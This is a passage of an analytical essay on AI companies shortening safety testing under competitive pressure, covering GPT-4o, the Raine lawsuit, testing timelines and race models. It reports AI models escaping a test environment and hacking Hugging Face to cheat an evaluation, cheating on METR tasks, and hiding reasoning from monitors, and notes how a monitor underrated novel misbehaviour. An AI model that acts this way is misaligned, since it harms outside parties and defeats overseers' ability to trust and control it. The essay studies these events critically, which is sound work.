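The most serious claim in the Fortune report comes from one source, who said that a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion. The researcher told colleagues that the risk might be "high" rather than "medium". If that was right, and no safeguard brought the score back down, OpenAI had released a model that it should not have deployed under its own rule.

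OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests' method and that "medium" was correct. It had published its results in the system card two months earlier. For text, its researchers compared GPT-4o's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers and measured how far each changed people's opinions. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. That put the model just over the line from low to medium under thresholds the researchers had registered in advance. The Safety Advisory Group rated the model "borderline medium" before safeguards.

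OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's voice as low after surveying more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as clips recorded by humans, and its spoken conversations shifted them 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the measured effects were close to zero.

These results suggest that the model is far from able to swing a national election. They favour OpenAI's account of the score but don't settle the matter, because the system card's section on persuasion mentions neither the higher ratings nor a flawed test, so outsiders can't compare the researcher's method with the one OpenAI preferred. OpenAI's point about hundreds of millions of safe users doesn't help much here, since small shifts in many people's political opinions would not show up as accidents.

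The episode does support the complaint about time. A longer review is meant to address disputes over whether a test is flawed, and at OpenAI the dispute came up after the model was already public. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and some critics objected (Fortune, 2025).

### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court. Their son had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they link his death to how OpenAI released GPT-4o. They allege that Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May when he learned of Google's event, that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that he personally overruled staff who asked for more time for red teaming. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death.

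These are allegations that the plaintiffs hope to prove. The claim about a single week adds little, because the Post had published it a year earlier. Two of the others go further than the press reports. The Post and Fortune reported that OpenAI had fixed a date and wouldn't move it, whereas the Raines allege that it had planned a later launch and brought it forward. They also allege that Altman refused more time, while Fortune's source said Murati did. Internal schedules or sworn testimony could settle both points, and could document a motive that so far has only been attributed to OpenAI.

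### What would more time have found?

More time would certainly have helped with the persuasion score. It would also have let the Safety Advisory Group study the results properly and outside organisations test the text version before its public release. OpenAI brought in two such organisations only after that release. METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, gave GPT-4o 86 tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo Research looked for the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers, and judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic deception.

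OpenAI's own tests also gave little cause for alarm. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials testing whether it could copy itself and acquire resources, and it solved 1 percent of professional-level hacking challenges. Testers can miss abilities that a more determined effort would reveal, and Apollo described its own effort as modest. Still, nothing in these results suggests that another month of the same tests would have stopped the launch. The staff who expected GPT-4o to pass were probably right about the model, at least for the dangers the framework covered.

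OpenAI's framework had no score or threshold for emotional dependence, so no finding about it could have blocked the release under the framework. During early testing, OpenAI noticed people talking to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI reported this under societal impacts in the system card, wrote that the instances appeared benign, and called for research into how such effects might develop over longer periods. Red-teamers did test for self-harm, but OpenAI listed it with violence and illegal erotica as a type of forbidden content. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests can't show how months of conversation affect a lonely teenager.

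OpenAI had a procedure for adding new categories of catastrophic risk to the framework. Harm to individual users might have qualified if it affected enough of them, since OpenAI's definition included severe harm to many people. But someone would have had to make that case before the launch, when there was hardly any evidence for it.

A few more weeks of testing for bioweapons and hacking risks would therefore have done nothing about the kind of harm alleged in the Raine case. OpenAI would have needed to follow a varied group of users for months and look for signs of dependence to find that harm, which would have been closer to a staged release than to a laboratory test. This is the best argument for learning from deployment in the GPT-4o case, but it holds only if the company looks for harms such as dependence.

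In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, according to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Frequent use can mean that people find a product helpful or that they depend on it, and a count of visits doesn't show which. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI's tests again missed the problem before release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that this was partly because nobody had explicitly told the testers to look for it.

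## Have staff warnings met the same reasons since 2025?

After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing in future. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" to evaluate new models and would normally expect "several months", according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The newspaper compared this with the six months of testing for GPT-4, but testing had already been cut to a single week for GPT-4o.

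Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person who knew how OpenAI was testing o3, a reasoning model it released later that month. This person said the tests had been more thorough when the technology "was less important", and called the new approach "reckless". Another source recalled that GPT-4's testers had discovered dangerous capabilities two months into their work. This is a good argument for a long testing period, since a team with only a week would have missed them, though testers who already know about these capabilities can look for them from the first day and may need less time to find them in later models.

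Some of the complaints were about how OpenAI tested its models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models specially trained for misuse, but the Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing intermediate versions of a model, called "checkpoints", and then releasing a later version.

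OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems work, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This implied that speed mattered, but in these accounts he did not explain why. Some sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The person who knew about the o3 tests said, "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Customer demand is a commercial reason to hurry even for a company with no rivals. As with GPT-4o, others attributed the competitive motive to OpenAI, while the company's public defence was that it had tested the model properly.

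### Can automation replace time?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the automated testing in use a year later. Before release, OpenAI took past conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results. It did something similar with its own employees' coding sessions, simulating outside systems so that the model couldn't do any real damage. When OpenAI asked another model to pick out the real session from each pair of real and simulated sessions, that model did little better than chance.

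Software can check far more conversations this way than people could read, so OpenAI's claim to need fewer days is plausible. But the company's own figures show a weakness in its monitor, the program that flags bad behaviour. To test how the monitor handled new kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI deleted one kind at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95 percent of the serious cases as at least moderate, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious, and OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious. OpenAI said it was building further checks to pick up unusual cases among those rated lower.

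Automated tests therefore save the most time on dangers that someone has already described. They would have been less useful for catching GPT-4o's flattery in spring 2025.

### What do the testing periods measure?

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the most convenient list of published testing periods. Miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and advises readers to check the original sources. The table combines some of the list's figures with those from the developers, the testers and the press.

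| Model and release date | Reported time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | More than six months | OpenAI's own testing and revision after training | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week, or nine days | The last safety tests before launch | The Washington Post; Kahn and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About ten weeks | Outside red teaming before launch | OpenAI |
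| o1-preview, September 2024 | Six days | METR's access before its tests ended | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Seven days | METR's access to an earlier version | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | "Just days" | Evaluations by staff and outside testers | Financial Times, as reported by JikGuard |
| o3, April 2025 | 15 days, or three weeks | METR's work on earlier versions | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks | METR's access before release | METR |
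| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), February 2026 | Three working days | Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Eight days | Biosecurity tests by SecureBio, an outside group | miclchen |

GPT-4's six months cover everything OpenAI did to the model after training, including repairs. Most of the later figures cover only one outside group's access, so comparing the two doesn't show that testing became twenty times less thorough. The periods haven't shrunk steadily either. METR got GPT-4.5 one week before release and GPT-5 four weeks before. Many developers publish no figure, and miclchen warns that the models on the list may not be typical.

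Very short testing periods limit what testers can do. METR said it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" with simple tools and expected more effort to bring out better performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to develop would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most of the risks it covers. METR had roughly that long with GPT-5, at four weeks, though its active work took three.

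Developers also need time to fix the faults that testers find. The Financial Times (2023) reported that outsiders who examined GPT-4 for security risks found its answers became considerably safer during the long testing period. A company can automate testing to find faults faster and still leave its engineers too little time to fix them.

Once testers have enough time to run their experiments, access to more information may help them more than extra time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. OpenAI's system card for o3 reported METR's warning that a model could hide its abilities without leaving any sign in its outputs, a problem that extra days spent reading only the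 outputs would not have solved.

A model's behaviour during testing can also make the results unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement. Another fortnight of the same tests would mostly have produced more cheating, without settling how to count it.

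OpenAI has since offered outsiders more time and access. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, which planned to put a team of six inside the company for four months with access to training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but pointed out that it fell short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

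### The December 2025 "code red"

Three years after Google declared a "code red", Altman declared one at OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he sent staff a memo on 1 December that called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told them to delay other work, including advertising. Google's new model, Gemini 3, was ahead of OpenAI's models in most public rankings. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

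Some OpenAI employees reportedly asked the company to release GPT-5.2 later, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. They wanted more time to "improve it", which could equally mean making it safer or making it better at tasks such as spreadsheets. On that evidence, they were asking for a better product, not warning that GPT-5.2 was unsafe.

Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reported a separate worry that is closer to a safety objection. Some staff were concerned that OpenAI was relying more on user feedback to improve ChatGPT, after earlier versions trained heavily on users' reactions had become too agreeable. The concern was about training, and the article did not link it to the request for a later release date. It also matters for iterative deployment, because a company that learns from what its users like may train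 its models to flatter them.

The dispute over the release date is easier to assess. According to anonymous sources in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the launch forward because of competitors. An OpenAI executive denied this to Fortune (2025), saying the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI executives added that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean it existed before Altman's memo. If so, OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in ten days, but the testing doesn't show which release date it had originally chosen.

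Altman's memo gave a commercial reason to hurry. ChatGPT's traffic had fallen, and he was worried about losing consumers to Google. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that Google's model had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that OpenAI hoped to end the code red in January.

### Two employees' emails about monitoring

A better-documented warning became public on 29 September 2026, when Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in The New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*) that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing them.

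The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to the full report, which DT Next reprinted. The employees said the company added no security measures. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about vulnerabilities in software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers dismissed them or acted too slowly.

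The Times viewed the messages, so the warning is documented. The executives' answer is a little less certain, because the reporters paraphrased it and did not say who gave it. They wrote that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. That doesn't show that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails. The executives may also have given other reasons, such as a belief that the existing monitoring was good enough.

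The Times reported a deadline, but mentioned no rival and nothing that OpenAI hoped to learn from users. The company sets its own deadlines and can move them, so the executives must have had some further reason for keeping to this one. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of a security firm, told the Times that OpenAI seemed to have "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". He was speaking as an outsider about the company's security in general.

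Some OpenAI employees had reached a similar conclusion earlier. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which summarises a report based on five sources, describes warnings to managers and the board before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that too many employees could see the company's source code. Some of those who complained came to believe that the leadership cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. The warnings were about theft and spying, so they support the claim about OpenAI's priorities but are not evidence of how it tested models.

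### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked organisations including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Nobody had told them to. By the end of September, the Times had counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organisations, including US government agencies' websites.

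Neither competitive pressure nor iterative deployment would have been a good answer to the employees' emails. If OpenAI had paused its tests to improve the monitoring, a rival might have released a model first, but the rival's model would not have broken out of OpenAI's test environment. For this kind of danger, waiting can make people safer whatever competitors do. Iterative deployment would also have been a poor answer because the attack came out of a test and hit a company that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI did learn from the attack, but two of its employees had already told it that the monitoring was weak.

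The sequence of events doesn't prove that the executives could have prevented the attack by listening to staff. The Times did not report that the emails concerned the same models or tests as the attack. Whether monitoring would have worked in July also depends on how quickly someone would have noticed the bad behaviour and stopped it. Extra measures in the spring might also have failed, since OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the attack and its latest model still got through them and reached the internet in September.

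Some independent evidence suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was good. A few weeks before the attack, METR praised the company's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" (the use of its models inside the company), which had brought several incidents to light. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour. But the employees had complained about monitoring during tests, and a company can monitor its staff's use of a model more closely than it monitors the model in a test environment. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that allowed OpenAI to review the text, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

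OpenAI's later statements support the employees more strongly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the incident exposed vulnerabilities and that the company responded with strict controls on training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company should not rely on sealed test environments alone, and that it now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal deployment where they can use tools. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks to make these changes. After the attack, OpenAI therefore greatly expanded the monitoring that its employees had called inadequate. The employees were probably right about the weakness, though nobody can show that fixing it earlier would have protected Hugging Face.

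OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising safety issues. He said it continued to evolve its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some AI development. In the statements DT Next printed, he did not dispute the emails or defend the executives' answer to them.

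The Times described ignored warnings only at OpenAI, but Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, so the problem is wider than one company's management. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, told the paper that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI because of its poor security and careless training, but that other companies were not much better.

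### A resignation over iterative deployment

Four days after the Times report, David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee, criticized iterative deployment in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He wrote that OpenAI was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He described iterative deployment as a habit of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, and argued that advanced AI now needs precautions like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

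Robinson's description leaves out the precautions in OpenAI's own 2022 account. But he saw up close how OpenAI carried them out, and he complained that the company no longer took enough care over them. He published after resigning, so this is a critic's description of OpenAI's reasoning, not an answer an executive gave him.

In 2025 OpenAI argued that deployment helps safety. Eighteen months later, a former employee said that deployment no longer did. The company's spokesperson replied that OpenAI was "making sure our models don't become more capable than we can safely manage", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

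### Staff who doubt that companies can safely release their new models

The employees who complained about GPT-4o and o3 wanted more time, but by late 2026 some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that more time would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

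According to the sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Researchers also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading "cover story" to the people monitoring them. If so, the usual request for a few more weeks of testing is much less useful, because a model that can mislead its testers may pass however long they test it. OpenAI published some evidence for this concern in the GPT-6 Astra System Card, which reports that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers told it to try. The card also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

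One proposal discussed was to keep the best models for internal use only. This would remove the risk of misuse by the public but also end the gradual exposure that OpenAI once considered essential. An Anthropic spokesperson raised a different objection, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face strongly supports that view. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle course that would give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

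OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company told Mills that it had to release models because of competition, or that releasing them was the way to learn.

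Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This was a prediction about decisions the companies had not yet made, not an account of an overruled objection. IBTimes UK noted that Axios had not named the employees or reported any executive's response to that charge.

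## Does competition force a company to release?

Executives at Google and OpenAI rarely defended a contested launch by saying that rivals had forced it, though employees and reporters often gave this as the real reason. Competition is a good reason to release only if rivals will release anyway, delay would seriously hurt the company, and waiting would make nobody safer. Game theorists have studied how competing developers respond to each other, and philosophers have studied the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. The chatbot market since 2022 offers some evidence of how much a late start hurts a company.

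### How a race makes developers less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model that later work on AI races cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability equal to the winner's own *s*, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

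A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions improves its chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and capabilities range from 0 to *μ*. If that comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. A large *μ* means skill matters far more than cutting corners.

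The table uses the paper's formulas with *μ* = 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as raising its capability from the lowest possible level to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
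| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which extra teams lower the risk. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

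Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when taking fewer precautions is worthwhile. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes half the possible precautions, and one that is tied with the second team takes none.

This explains why a company would rush but doesn't justify it. With two teams, full enmity and no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double to 0.5. Rushing leaves both teams worse off, but neither can avoid that outcome by being careful alone.

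The model also assumes a single prize that one team wins for good. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries racing to build superintelligence, instead lets the winner's advantage range from nothing to everything. The advantage from launching a chatbot first is probably much closer to nothing, since Google could still enter the market after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### When rivals can slow down together

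Armstrong's teams choose their safety once and never react to each other, whereas real companies watch their competitors for years. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, named five conditions that make it easier for developers to be careful together:

- high trust, when each developer expects the others to cooperate
- shared upside, when everyone gains a lot if everyone is careful
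- low exposure, when a developer that is careful alone loses little
- low advantage, when a developer gains little by cutting corners while the others are careful
- shared downside, when everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful

An executive who cites competition as a reason for release is mostly making a claim about exposure, the harm a company would suffer by waiting alone. Even if that claim is true, the other conditions can still favour an agreement. Askell and colleagues also thought that people pay too much attention to relative gains and losses and too little to absolute ones.

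In two recent papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two selfish firms would slow down without a government making them. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), more advanced technology brings a higher risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage increase in profits from the next step is greater than the percentage risk of losing them all. As an invented example, suppose another year of development would raise profits by 20 percent. If the risk of disaster is 5 percent, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 30 percent, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

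At that point the firms have a coordination problem, and whether they stop depends on what each can see and believe about the other. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop, but if they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. Trust matters too, because a firm that strongly suspects its rival would never stop has no reason to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competing firms that can pause and restart development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either racing or pausing can sustain itself. Pausing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm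 that keeps developing during a pause can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. This is a modest argument for openness about unreleased models, which a company could provide by publishing test results without releasing the models.

Competition therefore doesn't always force companies to race, even in models where they care only about profit. But the firms in these models hold back because a disaster would destroy their own businesses. Bad diving advice from Bard would not have ended Google's profits, so a firm in either model would have ignored it. When harms fall mainly on users, any restraint has to come from something else, such as the law, the company's reputation or its executives' consciences.

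Some executives have said they would like to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By September, Amodei was publicly calling for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk had voiced support. These statements fit the idea that the companies face a coordination problem. However, what Hassabis and Amodei said in January committed them to little, because every competitor was so unlikely to pause.

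Researchers have turned the same problem into a game for experiments. In the version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development always earns more in that round, but each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out what happens if each company must pick one policy for the whole race. If a company that is always unsafe has less than about a 52 percent chance of losing everything, both companies choose unsafe development. Above about 92 percent, both choose safe development. In the very wide range between those figures, each company does best by copying the other, so a rival's choice is a good selfish reason to make the same one, whether it is safe or unsafe.

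### Does competition make people behave worse?

Race models assume that competitors pursue their own payoffs and have no scruples. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested whether competition affects the moral behaviour of real people. They asked research teams around the world to design an online experiment on the question, received 95 designs, selected 50 at random and ran the 45 that were ready. 18,123 people took part, about 400 per design. In one experiment, participants solved puzzles, reported their own scores and were paid ten pence for each correct answer they reported. Those in the competitive group got a further 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent, which gave them more reason to lie.

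Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If you picked one person at random from a competitive group and one from a control group, the competitor would have behaved better about 48 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. Results varied a lot between designs. Four showed a clear negative effect and one showed a clear positive effect. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no convincing effect.

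Huber and colleagues warned against reading too much into the average. The participants were strangers competing online for small sums, and in four designs the competitive and control groups dropped out at different rates, which may have inflated the effect. An executive deciding on a launch has far more at stake and must answer to reviewers and lawyers. The study is therefore weak evidence about how executives decide, though it does count against the idea that competition almost automatically makes people abandon their scruples.

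One of the 45 teams reported in The Conversation (2023) that the losers of its competition became more dishonest, with an effect of −0.34, while the winners didn't change. The team found this while exploring its data and had not yet replicated it. But the title of the AI race experiment makes the same claim about falling behind, and both "code reds", at Google in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025, came when the company was afraid of losing ground. If the pattern is real, a company's judgement about safety is least reliable when it thinks it is losing, which is also when its executives are most likely to cite competition.

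### How much harm would waiting prevent?

An executive may accept that a release will do some harm but argue that a rival's product would do the same harm anyway. The following example, which uses invented numbers, helps to test this argument.

Suppose a chatbot released today would cause 100 units of expected harm, spread evenly over the next 50 weeks. If the company never released it, some of its users would go to a rival's chatbot, which would cause 60 of those units anyway. The decision to release therefore adds 40 units. The staff are asking for four more weeks of testing.

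| Choice | Expected harm over 50 weeks |
|---|---|
| Release now | 100 |
| Never release | 60 |
| Wait four weeks, and testing leads to no improvement | About 97 |
| Wait four weeks, and testing leads to fixes that remove a quarter of the harm | About 74 |

With competition, the harm that the company can prevent by staying out of the market falls from 100 to 40. It would fall to zero only if the rival's product did as much harm to as many people.

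Staff usually ask for a delay, though, and the argument that people would just use a rival's product has little force against delaying a system to fix it. It is an argument against withholding the system permanently. Keeping the chatbot off the market for four weeks prevents only about 3 units of harm, but the repairs prevent another 23. The rival's product doesn't reduce that second figure, because people will be using the company's chatbot after the four weeks whether or not it was delayed, and they are better off with a safer version.

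If the business the company also loses by delaying and the benefits its users miss are together worth 10 of the same units, testing has to remove about 7 percent of the harm to be worth the wait. Putting these losses and the harm on one scale is debatable, since shareholders bear some of the losses and users bear the harm. Bard's testers had already seen it give dangerous advice, so fixes could well have removed more than 7 percent of the harm. Many of the staff who complained about GPT-4o expected it to pass its tests, which gives an executive a better case for going ahead.

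The 60 is the least reliable number in the example because it depends on how a rival would react. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, found a similar problem in reasoning about jobs. The simple calculation compares a person with whoever would replace them, but the replacement leaves another job empty, someone else fills that one, and so on. If one AI company waits, its rival might feel less pressure and also test for longer, or it might gain users and money and speed up. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the career advice group 80,000 Hours recommends asking anyone who claims to make little difference because they are replaceable to explain their reasoning in detail. The same advice would apply to an executive who says a rival will do the harm anyway.

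Delaying a release can also help even if nobody finds a fault in the model. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled the release of an AI that helps both attackers and defenders. If both sides get it on the same day, the defenders may have to keep improving just to stay as secure as they were. If the defenders get it first, they gain a protective lead, which the developer has to weigh against the drawbacks of releasing to everyone else later. Competition matters more in this case, because a rival that releases an equally capable model to everyone would end that lead.

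### "Someone else will do it"

The claim that a rival will do the harm anyway is a version of an old excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could say much the same.

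Even so, he thinks people who judge actions entirely by their consequences will find the excuse hard to refute. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, takes Glover to be defending that view, under which an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. His main reply is that actions which seem to make no difference often have side effects. The scientist could have done useful research elsewhere. Taking the job also makes that kind of work slightly more respectable among his colleagues, whereas refusing on principle would make it slightly less respectable and leave him free to campaign against it.

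Some side effects feed on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. AI releases can also set off a spiral. Google held its chatbots back until ChatGPT appeared, and then it hurried. If an OpenAI executive had said in November 2022 that Google would soon release a chatbot anyway, OpenAI's own launch would have helped make that prediction come true. OpenAI had reportedly been hurrying because of rumours about a rival's chatbot. In a spiral, every company can truthfully say that the others are rushing, and saying so in public may also lower the trust that Fudenberg and Koh's firms needed to stop.

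Glover also considers harms too small for anyone to notice. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover concludes that each bandit has done as much harm as before, a hundredth of the total. If several companies' chatbots each make people slightly more dependent or slightly easier to persuade, no company can excuse itself by saying its contribution is too small to measure.

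The same excuse is common in debates about arms sales. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* attributes a version of it to Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, replies that the sales often do make a regime's victims worse off. One country's weapons may replace another's, but a sale can also harm the victims through what it expresses, and each seller adds to that harm. Releasing a chatbot is different from arming a dictator, but some of what an AI company adds may be just as hard to replace. For example, users may trust a product's mistakes more when it carries a well-known company's name.

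Glover does not claim that side effects always invalidate the excuse. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. A minor AI company that nobody imitates is in roughly that position, unlike Google or OpenAI.

Some people would refuse the chemical weapons job even if refusing changed nothing. Glover names this view after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that lies might come into the world but should not come through him. Glover is sceptical, because other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in wrongdoing. Still, an employee who holds this view will not be persuaded by any calculation about what rivals would do. In applying replaceability to career choice, MacAskill (2014) asks what a person has most altruistic reason to do, which he distinguishes from what they are obliged to do.

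### What does a late start cost?

If a company could permanently lose its market by delaying a few weeks, the loss in the worked example might be 50 units instead of 10, and the company should release. Schillace made this kind of claim in his email at Microsoft.

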